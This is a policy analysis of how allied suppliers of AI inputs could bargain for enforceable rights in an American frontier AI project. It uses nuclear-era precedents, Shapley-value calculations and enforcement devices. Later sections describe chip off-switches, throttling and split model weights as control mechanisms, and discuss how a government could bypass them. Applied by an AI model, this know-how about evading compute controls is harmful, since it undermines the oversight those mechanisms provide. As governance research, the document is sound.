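Secrecy made the 1943 consent clause possible but fragile. Congress would probably never have approved a foreign veto over an American weapon, and its leaders demanded the veto's removal when they found out about it. Belgium also disliked the secrecy of its own agreement. In a memorandum quoted in *The Ambassador in Belgium (Kirk) to the Secretary of State*, the Belgians pointed out in 1947 that everybody already knew who was buying Congolese uranium. Voters and members of parliament cannot demand that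 another government keep a promise they have never heard of. If an American president secretly promised South Korea access to frontier models, the next president might not know about it.

Approval by Congress would have given Britain better protection. Under section 8 of the 1946 Act, a new treaty approved by the Senate, or an agreement "hereafter approved by the Congress", would have overridden the Act's restrictions. Neither the Quebec Agreement nor the *modus vivendi* qualified. Lovett's lawyers had advised him that the *modus vivendi* was too informal to need the Senate's consent, which made it easy to sign but also to ignore. In October 1949 a British minister told parliament that no formal agreement governed the cooperation (Hansard, 1949).

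Britain got a durable agreement only in 1958. Congress first changed the law to let the United States share weapon designs with allies that had already made substantial progress of their own, which in practice meant Britain, because it had tested a hydrogen bomb the year before. The resulting Mutual Defence Agreement is still in force, and in 2024 the two governments removed its expiry date. It has lasted because Congress publicly authorized it and because each side still has something to offer. The U.S. Code still reflects this second condition, allowing a country to receive some kinds of nuclear information only while it makes "substantial and material contributions" to mutual defence.

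Congressional approval protects a partner only partly. A later statute can override an earlier treaty, at least in American courts. Congress can also act against a partner, as it did in December 2019 when it barred the transfer of F-35s to Turkey unless Turkey gave up the S-400. But a government has to break a public treaty openly, which takes more political effort than letting a secret one lapse.

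In 1947, more than a year after Congress had ended the bargain, the United States reopened it because it needed ore, which is good evidence that a continuing need helps a supplier. Britain could still withhold its stock of uranium, so it avoided the worst of the hold-up problem, but it got little for the ore because it depended on American aid. Allies that depend on the United States for defence against China or North Korea would face the same difficulty.

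New suppliers then weakened the position of the old ones. British and American efforts to find more ore had greatly increased both countries' supplies by 1953, according to Arneson, and by the end of the decade the United States had so much uranium that it was limiting new purchases. Most people in 1944 had thought uranium was rare and did not expect this. High prices and guaranteed government orders had sent thousands of prospectors into the American West. An ally should be careful about assuming that today's bottleneck in AI will outlast a determined American effort to remove it, though a new source of EUV machines would be much harder to develop than a new source of uranium.

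### Where the comparison with AI fails

Atomic bombs could be counted, and only a president could decide to use one, so a right of consent had a clear meaning. People use an AI model millions of times a day, and no foreign government could approve each use. An allied veto would have to apply to a few larger decisions, such as starting a training run or releasing a new model, as in Forethought's proposal. Even then, a company could make many small improvements without making any decision the veto covered.

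AI suppliers may have more bargaining power than these precedents suggest. Replacing the sources of F-35 landing gear and fuselage panels took about three years, while developing a competitor to ASML would probably take ten or more. But AGI might arrive before a shortage took effect, and AI might learn to produce the inputs that allies supply, a risk F-35 partners did not face.

The largest difference is that private companies own the AI models and most of the inputs to them. In the 1940s, governments took charge of what their companies produced. Canada expropriated its uranium company, Eldorado, in January 1944. Belgium left its mine in private hands but promised in writing that the ore would be delivered. The American government owned the bomb, so Roosevelt could offer a say over its use. Private companies make the F-35's parts, but the Pentagon controls the design and decides which countries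 may buy the aircraft.

Neither the South Korean nor the American government is a party to most of the contracts for supplying Korean memory to American AI laboratories. If Washington promised Seoul access to a model, it would need the developer's agreement or a law requiring the developer to provide it. Seoul would also have to ensure that Korean companies delivered the memory, even if another customer offered more.

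This could partly protect the allies, because an American company that depends on Korean memory has its own reasons to stay on good terms with the South Korean government and might resist a president who wanted to break the deal. But companies change suppliers, merge and go bankrupt, and a promise from OpenAI would not bind whichever laboratory overtook it. An ally that wanted rights like Belgium's would first have to take responsibility for its company's deliveries, as Belgium did. It would then need terms that bound any American developer using its input.

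## Whether allies gain by bargaining together

The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan have mostly dealt with Washington separately over chips, and none has obtained an enforceable share in American AI. Many proposals for middle powers (countries with substantial but limited influence) therefore recommend negotiating as a group. Whether this would get them more depends partly on whether their inputs complement or replace one another. A simple calculation suggests that some suppliers would do better negotiating separately.

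### Essential suppliers and rival suppliers

In 1953 the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint gain according to what each party contributes. Imagine that the parties join a project one at a time, and each receives whatever its arrival adds to the value the group can produce. That amount depends on who is already there, so Shapley took the average over every possible order of arrival:

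Shapley value = average of (value of the group with the party − value of the group without it)

This example involves the United States and two suppliers, A and B. The project always needs the United States, and it is worth 1 if it can go ahead and 0 if it can't. The table shows whose arrival makes the project possible.

| Order of arrival | Both suppliers essential | Either supplier is enough |
|---|---|---|
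| US, A, B | B | A |
| US, B, A | A | B |
| A, US, B | B | US |
| B, US, A | A | US |
| A, B, US | US | US |
| B, A, US | US | US |

If both suppliers are essential, each of the three parties completes the project in two of the six orders and gets 1/3. If either supplier alone is enough, the United States completes it in four orders and gets 2/3, leaving 1/6 for each supplier.

Now suppose the suppliers merge into one bargainer. Only two parties remain, the project needs both, and each gets 1/2.

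| | Suppliers' joint share apart | Suppliers' joint share merged |
|---|---|---|
| Both essential | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Either is enough | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Two essential suppliers each have a veto, so if they merge they give up one veto and their combined share falls. The loss is larger with four essential suppliers, whose combined share falls from 4/5 to 1/2. Rival suppliers, however, gain from merging because the United States can no longer play them off against each other.

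Most real inputs fall between these extremes. Let a be the fraction of the project's value that the United States could get with supplier A alone, and b the fraction with B alone. Going through the six orders again gives the suppliers a joint share of (4 − a − b)/6 if they bargain separately. Merging therefore increases their joint share if a + b is more than 1.

In a long race the United States needs both Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese packaging, so a and b are low, and by this formula the Dutch and Taiwanese governments should bargain separately. In memory, by contrast, South Korea has a rival in Micron, which makes its high-bandwidth memory in Taiwan and Japan. Suppose the project could achieve 90% of its value with Korean memory alone and 60% with Micron's alone. South Korea and the governments that host Micron's plants would together get 42% of the value if they bargained separately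 and 50% if they bargained jointly.

Rivals also gain little from bargaining together unless nearly all of them join. If four countries could each host the same data centre, each would get a share of 1/20. If two of them merged, the pair would get 1/12, slightly less than the 1/10 they would get in total separately. So Norway and Sweden would gain little from agreeing common terms for data centres while developers could still go to Texas or the Gulf.

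These fractions are not forecasts, because the formula assumes that a supplier can refuse without harming itself and that everyone believes it will refuse. That is far from true of the Netherlands or Taiwan. A coalition might help more by making refusal less harmful and more credible than by changing how the gain is divided.

### What the United States can withhold

Washington controls four things that allies would find hard to replace, and since the start of 2025 it has restricted each of them or threatened to.

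| What Washington can withhold | Recent instance | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | A January 2025 rule would have capped purchases by many countries, including NATO members Poland and Portugal | The Trump administration dropped it that May, just before companies had to comply |
| Frontier models | A June 2026 order barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models | The Commerce Department lifted it after 18 days |
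| Market access | President Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries in January 2026 over Greenland | Trump withdrew the threat within days |
| Defence support | The United States stopped sending weapons and intelligence to Ukraine in March 2025 | Supplies resumed about a week later, after Ukraine accepted a proposed ceasefire |

American chips give Washington leverage even over AI projects that allies design to be independent. Noetra, a Japanese consortium with investment from 44 companies and organisations, is developing Japanese AI models for robots and factories. Brookings reports that Noetra's planned computing cluster will use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin processors, so it will depend on American export policy.

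The order on Anthropic's models is the most direct warning for a country that hopes to receive AI in return for its inputs. The company received it on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards. According to a letter from five U.S. senators (2026), the company and the Commerce Department then negotiated in private, some trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the department lifted all the controls on 30 June. The senators warned that allies might now doubt whether American systems would be available when they needed them.

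Leicht (2026) argues in *The Moonshot* that the order's effects on allies "weren't even seriously considered", and nobody seems to have meant it to punish them. This should still worry allies, because their leverage cannot influence a decision if the people making it forget about them.

The Ukrainian case is closest to what an ally in a dispute would face, because Washington withheld something vital and soon got a concession. Ukraine was at war and unusually dependent on American help, so the Netherlands could surely hold out longer. But American measures would still take effect sooner than most allied ones.

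### How a coalition could answer retaliation

Allies could agree to compensate whichever of them Washington punished. Trump's response to Ontario's electricity surcharge, for example, could have cost Canada $5 billion. If ten countries had split that loss, each would have paid $500 million, but the total would have been the same, so the surcharge would still have been a bad idea.

A coalition could also make retaliation more expensive for the United States. American buyers can avoid a tariff on one ally's steel by buying from another, but a tariff on every ally's steel raises American prices. This may not deter Trump, who has already imposed tariffs on steel from almost every country.

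The Greenland dispute is some evidence that allies gain by acting together. The eight countries kept a common position and Trump backed down, whereas Ontario, acting largely alone, soon gave way. But falling markets may have helped, and the eight were refusing a demand, which is probably easier to do together than making one.

Bargaining together would also let allies combine threats that work at different speeds, an advantage the Shapley value leaves out. If Washington blocked accelerator sales to the Netherlands, a halt to South Korean memory or Taiwanese packaging would affect American data centres much sooner than a Dutch freeze on new machines. The Dutch could threaten to withhold the equipment that is hardest to replace, and the East Asian members could make the threat that works fastest. But Taiwan and South Korea depend most on American protection, so they have the strongest reasons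 to stay out of a dispute between the Netherlands and Washington.

#### Separate deals

Washington prefers to negotiate with European countries one at a time. The Elcano Royal Institute points out that the US National Security Strategy treats a fragmented Europe as more manageable for American interests. Leicht expects the United States to offer members of any rival coalition good terms for leaving, and asks whether Britain would really refuse large data centre investments and a broad exemption from export controls.

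To prevent this, Leicht suggests that members commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure at the start, in a form that defectors could not take back. A less demanding option would be for members of a supplier coalition to ask for a clause on AI like the one South Korea obtained on chip tariffs, so that any access Washington offered to one of them would go to all. The United States would then gain less by favouring one member, but it would also have a reason to offer everyone less.

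Chatham House, a British think tank, argues that pooling works best when countries face common threats, trust one another and can enforce discipline, and that small groups may manage this more easily than large ones. The suppliers of AI inputs have mixed records on all three. Japan restricted chip materials to South Korea in 2019, and South Korea and the Netherlands each disagree with Washington about different parts of trade with China.

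*Technological Chokepoints* (Sim, Smith and Kakkad, 2026) advises governments to hold their leverage within allied coalitions and use it as a deterrent, not as a routine weapon. Deterrence suits defending a right the allies already have, but it is much less useful for winning a new one, because it preserves the status quo and the allies currently have no share to protect.

### Pax Silica

Most of the suppliers already belong to one group, Pax Silica, but the United States leads it. The State Department launched it in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (Kertai, 2026) lists seven first signatories: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The Netherlands attended the launch but signed only in June 2026, along with Germany and Argentina (IANS, *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains*,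 2026). The European Commission signed for the EU on 25 June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). France had opposed this at first.

Pax Silica's members also include Norway, Sweden and Finland, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), so the group has countries that supply lithography machines, memory, materials, testing and northern electricity. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts Taiwan as part of the group too and says critics object to Canada's absence.

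#### What members promise

The *Pax Silica Declaration* has no votes, quotas, deadlines or procedure for settling disputes. Its members "encourage" joint efforts, "intend" to cooperate on security and "seek" to build trusted networks. In the passage closest to a right in American AI, they say they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of technological advances shaping the AI economy. This commits them only to try, and the declaration does not tie what a country receives to what it supplies.

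The wording also became milder as the group grew. The December text in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* called for reducing "coercive" dependencies and for networks free from the control of "countries or entities of concern". A later version on the Lithuanian government's website refers to "excessive" dependencies and omits the phrase about control. Such changes make the declaration easier to sign but leave members with fewer commitments to hold one another to.

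In March, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) saw the access clause as a reversal of the January 2025 chip caps and noted that it carried no licensing requirements. Three months later, the Commerce Department barred the citizens of every other member from Anthropic's two best models. Elcano had expected Pax Silica to distinguish allies from clients and give allies priority in a disruption, but the June order made no such distinction. The Netherlands and the EU signed the promise of access while that order was in force.

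#### A commitment to one coalition

In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that had signed a separate American statement on AI opportunity. In the letter, quoted in The Jerusalem Post, the department described signing the Pax Silica Declaration as a commitment incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Countries that also joined China's new AI organisation, as Kazakhstan had, would lose their place in the American one, according to TechCentral's *Leaked letter reveals US plan to split the world’s AI alliances* (2026).

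The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish whether officials would send it. Brookings notes that the draft never names China and that the phrase is broad enough to cover an independent group of allies. A suppliers' coalition that asked for a share in American AI would have expectations that conflicted with Washington's, so a country might have to risk its place in Pax Silica to join one.

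On 15 November ten members signed a further declaration in San Francisco. They were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). The Netherlands, Germany and the EU did not sign. The signatories agreed to protect sensitive technologies, including production inputs and manufacturing skills, from theft and hostile takeovers. They also proposed five working groups, including one on supply chains.

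Funding for this effort is modest. In March the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, less than the average price of one ASML EUV machine. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not determine how much of that money Congress had appropriated or the department had spent.

Pax Silica may even reduce the suppliers' leverage, because both declarations encourage members to diversify their sources. Japan and South Korea want this as protection against China, but a new source of memory or glass cloth would also make the United States less dependent on Japan and South Korea. The working group on supply chains would be a natural place for suppliers to propose terms for AI access, but so far there is no report that any of them has.

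### An allied frontier project as an outside option

Allies would be in a stronger position if they could build frontier AI themselves. With two parties, the Shapley value gives the allies

(1 + w − d) / 2

where w is the value of what they could do without the United States, and d is the value of what the United States could do without them, both as fractions of the joint project. If the United States could achieve 40% alone and the allies nothing, the allies would get 30%. If the allies' own project were worth 10%, they would get 35%. Each point of outside value adds half a point to their share, whether or not they ever build the project.

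#### The case for pooling

In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose that "AI bridge powers", countries with AI talent and computing but too little to compete alone, develop advanced AI together. They argue that the cost of training a model, unlike the cost of using it, does not grow with the number of users, so ten countries that train one model together avoid paying for the same training ten times. They project that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028 and the leading computing cluster $20.6 billion.

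Members would receive access and licensing rights in proportion to the money, computing, data or staff they contributed, much as members do at CERN, the European physics laboratory. Abecassis and colleagues argue that the project would be useful in negotiations even if it never took the lead. They note that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who have lived in California for years, so it doesn't show how many would move.

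Their timetable has already slipped. They expected five European "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 AI chips, by 2027. The European Commission opened the tender only on 30 July 2026, and the first sites should start operating around the middle of 2028.

#### Leicht's price and objections

Leicht, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, puts the cost of a serious attempt at about $500 billion over four years.

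| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Three million Blackwell-class chips and their data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to voters, regions and industries that might turn against the project | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Existing allied AI companies | $25 billion |
| Rented computing and public supercomputers, until the new sites open | $25 billion |
| Power and grid improvements | $13 billion |
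| Access to foreign AI agents | $3 billion |

Leicht's estimate is far above the blueprint's figures, mainly because Abecassis and colleagues price one cluster and one training run, while Leicht includes several years of experiments and the AI agents that would do much of the work. Leicht's estimate seems more realistic and may still be too low. The chips would equal about 7.5 million H100s. If the total sold by the end of 2025, 20 million H100-equivalents, grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach about 780 million four years later, and the allied project would have about 1% of it. The actual share could be several times higher, because later chips will give more computing for the same money and growth may slow.

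The cost of an allied project affects how much the threat to build one is worth. Suppose a joint project with the United States would be worth $10 trillion, and an allied project would have a one in five chance of producing half that value. Its expected value would be $1 trillion, or $500 billion after costs. That makes w 5%, which would add 2.5 percentage points, or $250 billion, to the allies' share. If the chance were only one in ten, the expected value would just cover the cost, and American negotiators could ignore the threat.

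#### Chips from the other side

Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge in their notes that the allies' own project would, in practice, depend on American chips. This dependence is the most serious weakness in the idea, because allies would need the project most if talks with Washington had failed, and that is when Washington would be most likely to stop selling them chips.

Leicht's answer is a "coercion shield". If the United States blocked chip sales to the project, the project's members would withhold the EUV machines, raw materials and, if East Asian countries joined, memory that American AI needs. Washington would only have to let Nvidia keep selling to willing customers, which is a much smaller demand than a vote in an American project. Nvidia would have reason to lobby for this because it would want the sales and need the supplies.

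But Leicht thinks Japan, South Korea and Britain are unlikely to join reliably, and expects a core of the EU, Canada and Australia. Without the East Asian countries, the shield would be mostly European lithography. Withholding it would take effect slowly, while an American chip ban would stop the project's growth almost at once. Withdrawing servicing would put pressure on chipmakers sooner, but many of them are in Taiwan and South Korea, which the project would hope to recruit. Using the leverage this way would also leave less of it for winning access to American models.

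Leicht concludes that governments will not spend $500 billion on what they still regard as a speculative technology, and recommends deals for access instead. Leicht also rejects a cheaper project that stays a few months behind the leaders, because second-best models will not be enough if Washington restricts the best ones, and allies can buy the best if it doesn't. That standard seems too strict for bargaining, since a country with an adequate model of its own can better endure 18 days, or 18 months, without an American one, and so can refuse a bad offer. Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, already provide some of that protection at little cost, though allied governments may not trust them in hospitals or power grids.

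Brookings proposes a smaller coalition that would develop AI for factories, transport and critical infrastructure, beginning with Noetra. Members would contribute money, technology, energy or guaranteed purchases in return for rights to shared computing and intellectual property, and major decisions would need a supermajority. The guaranteed purchases may be the most useful contribution. Public bodies in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year, so reserving even a small share would give allied developers a dependable income from money that governments had already budgeted. American sellers can also partly substitute European, Japanese and South Korean buyers for one another, and buyers in that position gain by bargaining together.

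## Terms that would still hold after the inputs are delivered

Suppose Washington promises an ally the right to a vote, computing power or access to a model, receives the ally's machines or memory, and then cancels that right. The ally's options depend largely on what it arranged before the first delivery. The table lists seven possible arrangements, using the delays that earlier sections estimated for each input.

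| Device | Inputs that suit it | What a breach looks like | Speed of the ally's response | Washington's way round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged delivery | Memory, packaging, materials, new machines | Cancelling the right after a large delivery | Weeks to stop shipments, four to 18 months to affect AI computing | Stockpiles, new suppliers |
| Continued servicing | Lithography and coating machines | Cancelling the right once the machines are running | Days to recall engineers, about a year to affect AI computing | Hiring the engineers, copying parts |
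| Hosted chips | Northern power and sites, or any input traded for chips | Deleting the model or sending no new chips | Immediate | Building elsewhere |
| Shutdown switches | Taiwanese fabrication | Running chips without the allies' approval | Days | Ordering chips without the switch |
| Split model weights | Hosted computing | Keeping a complete copy | None once the copy exists | Copying the model while it runs |
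| Equity | Any input, paid for partly in shares | Forcing a sale or freezing dividends | Years in court | Moving the work to another company |
| Treaty and US statute | Any input | Repealing or ignoring the law | Months of warning if Congress has to act | Emergency powers |

Hosted chips leave the ally with something useful after a breach. Most of the other devices only make the breach more expensive for Washington.

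### Deliveries in stages

In the earlier illustration, an ally trades machines worth 100 to the project for access that costs Washington 30. If the ally sends the machines in ten equal shipments and the access matters only at the end, Washington has good reason to cooperate for the first six shipments. After the eighth, the remaining machines are worth only 20, so Washington would gain by cancelling. An ally that foresaw this would refuse to send the eighth shipment, and the deal would collapse early.

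Computing can also arrive in stages. If each delivery of Korean memory brings South Korea another batch of accelerators, what the two sides still owe each other shrinks together, and neither can cancel without losing something it is still due. A vote on a decision five years away is much harder to deliver in stages. The agreement should also have no final shipment, which suits memory, packaging and photoresist because chipmakers need them every month.

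A buyer planning to default could stockpile first, so the agreement could limit customers to two months' stock and let the supplier's government inspect their warehouses. Photoresist needs such a limit least, because it spoils within about a year. But the ally could not stop Washington from paying for new suppliers, as the US did before it stopped using Turkey's F-35 parts.

### Servicing and spare parts

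American policy towards China suggests that officials think cutting off maintenance works. In April 2024 the Biden administration was urging the Dutch to stop companies servicing sensitive machines in China (Fortune, 2024). *The Lithography Loophole* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) still recommends this, because immersion DUV machines need specialised maintenance about every six months.

Such machines often run for months without maintenance and for much longer before they need a part, according to *Lithography*, by Graphien, a pseudonymous industry veteran. EUV machines probably deteriorate faster. In 2021 the mirror that collects light from the tin plasma lost 10% of its performance in about 46 days, according to Chen's *ASML H2 2021 EUV update at SPIE*. At that rate, a machine would have about two thirds of its light after six months without cleaning or replacing the mirror, and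 would print fewer wafers. Newer mirrors may last longer.

ASML could act faster through software. Graphien suggests that a remote update could make machines in China less accurate, and that a later one could restore them. A similar update would suit a bargain with Washington, because the Dutch could reverse it as soon as they got their vote back. But a chipmaker that expected such an update could disconnect its machines, and good engineers might undo the change.

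The Netherlands may also lack the legal power to withdraw servicing. Graphien says Dutch licences cover goods and not technical services, but van Gerven (2024), in *ASML faces more restrictions in China*, relays a report that they cover maintenance as well as parts. The Dutch government should settle this in law before it offers guaranteed servicing.

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, doubts that withdrawing servicing would stop the machines. At a Semafor event in November, he said that if ASML left its Chinese customers' plants, someone else would immediately service the machines under another brand, as has happened to some of its peers. ASML would only lose control of its machines, according to Guancha, a Chinese news site. Fouquet has a commercial reason to say so, and EUV machines are harder to maintain than the DUV machines in China. But Washington could also hire some of ASML's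 engineers.

### Chips on allied soil

A host's leverage over the project depends on its share of the project's computing. If that computing is growing 2.5-fold a year, planned deliveries of new chips would take eight days to replace a site with 2% of the total. Replacing a site with 10% would take 38 days, and replacing one with half would take just over five months.

Half the computing in Forethought's plan would be outside the United States. That would seriously deter an American takeover if the host countries acted together, but each would have only a few per cent of it. An ally should also ask for a fixed share of all new chips, so that its part of the project does not shrink.

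### Shutdown switches

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a switch that several governments could control together:

1. Each AI chip contains thousands of small circuits called security blocks, and each block controls an operation the chip cannot do without.
2. A block generates a random number and sends it to the people who hold the authorisation keys.
3. If they approve, they use the keys to sign a licence for that number.
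4. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance of operations.
5. When the allowance runs out, the block stops the operation it controls.

The chip stops unless it keeps receiving approval, so nobody has to get an "off" signal into a sealed data centre. Each approval, or licence, might last a few days. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100.

#### Who should hold the keys

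Forethought proposes giving the leaders of all nine founding members access to the project's kill switches, in case the United States tried to take full control of the data centres after creating AGI. If any one government could stop the project alone, and each had a 2% chance per year of doing so by mistake, through a hack or in an unrelated quarrel, the chance of at least one stopping it in a given year would be 17%. Requiring six of the nine to sign each licence would be safer, since stopping the chips would then take four refusals.

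Even four governments might hesitate to shut everything down. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) points out that a complete shutdown also disrupts harmless work on the same system, and proposes continuous control of performance instead. Allies could more believably threaten to slow the project by a tenth than to stop it.

#### How close the technology is

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) classifies off-switches built into chips as plausible but without working prototypes. It calls shared government control of training runs "speculative", partly because nobody has settled how to manage the keys or what should happen if a signatory does not respond.

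Ansari cites an estimate that a related technology, which counts operations on a chip, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into widespread use. If off-switches took as long and work began in January 2027, they would become widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Rapid growth in computing capacity could help them spread faster. If every new chip had a switch and total capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, 84% of that capacity would have one after two years.

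*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that research on hardware controls cannot wait until governments need them, because changes take so long to reach commercial chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that the main obstacle is persuading countries and companies to adopt such controls, and that chipmakers might accept them in return for access to more markets. Nvidia has publicly opposed kill switches, so adoption looks at least as hard as the engineering.

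#### Whether they would stop the United States

Petrie designed the blocks mainly to resist a secret project with about $1 billion, and treats resisting a government with physical access to the chips as a more ambitious goal. The American government would have the chips and could demand Nvidia's designs.

It could more easily order new chips without the blocks, or with a public key that matches its own private key. If all new chips were free of allied control, the controlled chips would make up only 40% of the stock after a year. Allied inspectors could detect the change by taking apart a sample of finished chips, as Petrie suggests, and Taiwan could then refuse to package the rest. This protection would weaken as fabrication and packaging moved to Arizona.

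Ansari thinks governance hardware should aim to make tampering visible, as nuclear inspections do, rather than impossible. Detecting tampering would help an ally if it could then respond by other means, such as stopping memory shipments.

A switch could also work against the allies. If Washington alone controlled the switch, it could turn off the chips in Norway or South Korea, so hosting them would give those countries very little protection. An ally should refuse any switch on the chips it hosts unless it can keep them running itself.

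### Split model weights

Forethought proposes encrypting the model's weights, if this is technically feasible, distributing parts to each founding member, and requiring two thirds of the members to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights. Shamir secret sharing is an existing cryptographic method for this.

A straight line can be used to split a secret among three people so that any two of them can recover it. The line crosses the vertical axis at the secret, so if the secret is 7, the line might be y = 7 + 4x. Each person receives one point on the line as a share, either (1, 11), (2, 15) or (3, 19). Any two points determine the line and therefore the secret, while a single point is consistent with every possible secret. Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime number. *NOMAI* (2026) gives the general rule, which replaces the line with a polynomial of degree t,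 so that t + 1 shares recover the secret. If six of nine founders are needed to recover it, t is five.

The founders could use existing technology to split the short key that encrypts the weights. But they would have to recover the key to run the model, and the operator could then keep a copy of the weights.

#### Running a model without assembling it

Members could instead calculate with their shares without ever reassembling the weights. Adding is easy, because each member adds its own shares. But multiplying two shared numbers doubles the degree of the polynomial. With six-of-nine sharing, the degree rises from five to ten, and determining the polynomial then takes 11 shares. The project has only nine founders, so this simple method fails at the threshold Forethought wants.

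Other methods avoid that limit, but they require the members to exchange data for each round of multiplications. *SecureRouter* (2026) uses such a method between two parties and assumes that both follow the protocol, even if they try to learn each other's data. Allies worried about an American default could not assume that every party would follow the protocol.

*Unextractable Protocol Models*, by Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), proposes an approach that needs less computation. They divide the model into consecutive blocks of layers and give each participant only some of them. At regular intervals, neighbouring participants transform their weights, one using a random matrix and the other its inverse. The two changes cancel out, so the model behaves as before, but blocks copied before and after a change do not work together.

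In tests on models of about half a billion and one billion parameters, 10,000 such changes had almost no effect on performance. Making a change every 30 seconds slowed the model by about 3%. Someone who joined mismatched blocks needed at least 60% of the original training data to make them work again. These results are good, but the models tested were far smaller than frontier ones.

Long and colleagues also assume that no attacker controls more than a small part of the computing, whereas the United States would control half of it under Forethought's plan. The members could keep certain layers permanently outside the United States, but then the data for every token would have to cross an ocean. Light takes at least 60 milliseconds to travel through 6,000 kilometres of fibre and back, so the model could produce no more than about 16 tokens a second in each conversation. Many customers would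 tolerate that, but a project training its next model might not.

#### If someone copies the model

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a pack of cards. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, notes that building a large model leaves many people with access to its weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping weights at a few sites whose security another party can verify, but warns that protection against the most capable states could take many years to develop.

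Once the United States has a complete copy, an ally cannot get the model back by withholding its share of the weights. An ordinary frontier model will soon be out of date, and the project will still need memory, packaging and hosted computing to train the next one. But if the model is AGI, it might help American companies replace those inputs.

An ally should decide whether it wants a veto or access. Split weights are meant to protect a veto, but they would leave the ally without a working model if the project broke up. A complete copy in Seoul or Oslo would better protect that country's access, provided it also had enough chips to run the model. Washington would probably resist this, because every additional site makes theft easier.

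### Equity, treaties and American law

An ally could take part of its payment in shares of the AI developer and could sell them before a dispute. But most shareholders have little influence over how a company trains a model. When Intel, TSMC and Samsung bought stakes in ASML in 2012 to help pay for its research, their shares normally carried no votes.

A "golden share" can give its holder vetoes over specific company decisions. The US government received one in U.S. Steel in 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. An ally could ask for a similar share in an AI developer, but Washington could force the ally to sell it on national security grounds or move the work to a government laboratory. The project might reach AGI before an arbitrator awarded the ally compensation.

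A treaty could state which deliveries an ally may stop if the United States breaks its promise. International law already lets a country suspend a treaty after a serious breach, but an agreed list would leave less to argue about.

Supporting legislation should require American companies to provide the access, forbid officials to block it without a published reason, and let the ally's government sue in American courts. An order can take effect at once, as the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models did, but repealing a statute usually takes months, which would give the ally time to stop shipments. A president might still invoke emergency powers, and a later Congress could override the promise, as Congress overrode an earlier one with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

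### A Dutch deal that fails in its third year

Suppose the Netherlands guarantees the servicing of EUV machines from January 2027. In return it receives a vote in an American AGI project and a data centre on Dutch soil, which opens in January 2028 with 5% of the project's computing. The rest of the project grows but the Dutch site does not, so a year later the site has 2%.

On 1 January 2029, the first day of the third year, Washington cancels the vote and the American operator deletes the model from the Dutch site. The Hague recalls ASML's engineers and stops spare parts for plants in the United States, Taiwan and South Korea. The estimates rest on these assumptions:

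- A tenth of the EUV machines still working stop every three months.
- A lost exposure takes ten months to reduce computing in data centres.
- The project's computing would otherwise grow 2.5-fold a year, and the project shares the shortage equally with other customers.
- Washington stops exports of light sources from San Diego, and ASML runs out after three months.
- ASML loses 60% of its servicing income at once and all its EUV sales after month three, both at 2026 levels (about €3.3 billion a quarter for servicing and upgrades).

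| Months after default | EUV machines out of use | American project's computing below plan | ASML's lost sales so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 2%, replaced in eight days | None |
| 1 | 3% | None | €0.7 billion |
| 2 | 7% | None | €1.3 billion |
| 3 | 10% | None | €2 billion |
| 6 | 19% | None | €8 billion |
| 9 | 27% | None | €14 billion |
| 12 | 34% | Under 1% | €21 billion |
| 15 | 41% | 3% | €27 billion |
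| 18 | 47% | 6% | €33 billion |
| 24 | 57% | 16% | €46 billion |

For almost a year, the American project would be little affected apart from losing the Dutch site. By then ASML would have lost nearly half a year's sales at the late-2026 rate, and American tariffs could add to the Dutch losses. TSMC, which had no part in the dispute, would also be hurt before the project was. From about the seventh month, it might lose $3 billion of sales a quarter at 2026 prices.

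The assumptions favor the Dutch, because Taiwan and South Korea would probably try to keep the engineers. If hired engineers halved the failure rate, the project would be only about 8% short after two years. It might not run short at all if Washington gave it priority for the remaining wafers.

The United States would struggle to restore full servicing on its own because the machines' mirrors and lasers come from Germany. The Dutch would have more leverage if Germany agreed in advance to withhold replacements.

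The Netherlands would still have the chips in its data centre and could run an open-weight model on them. This would be useful to Dutch universities and companies, but it would not replace the vote.

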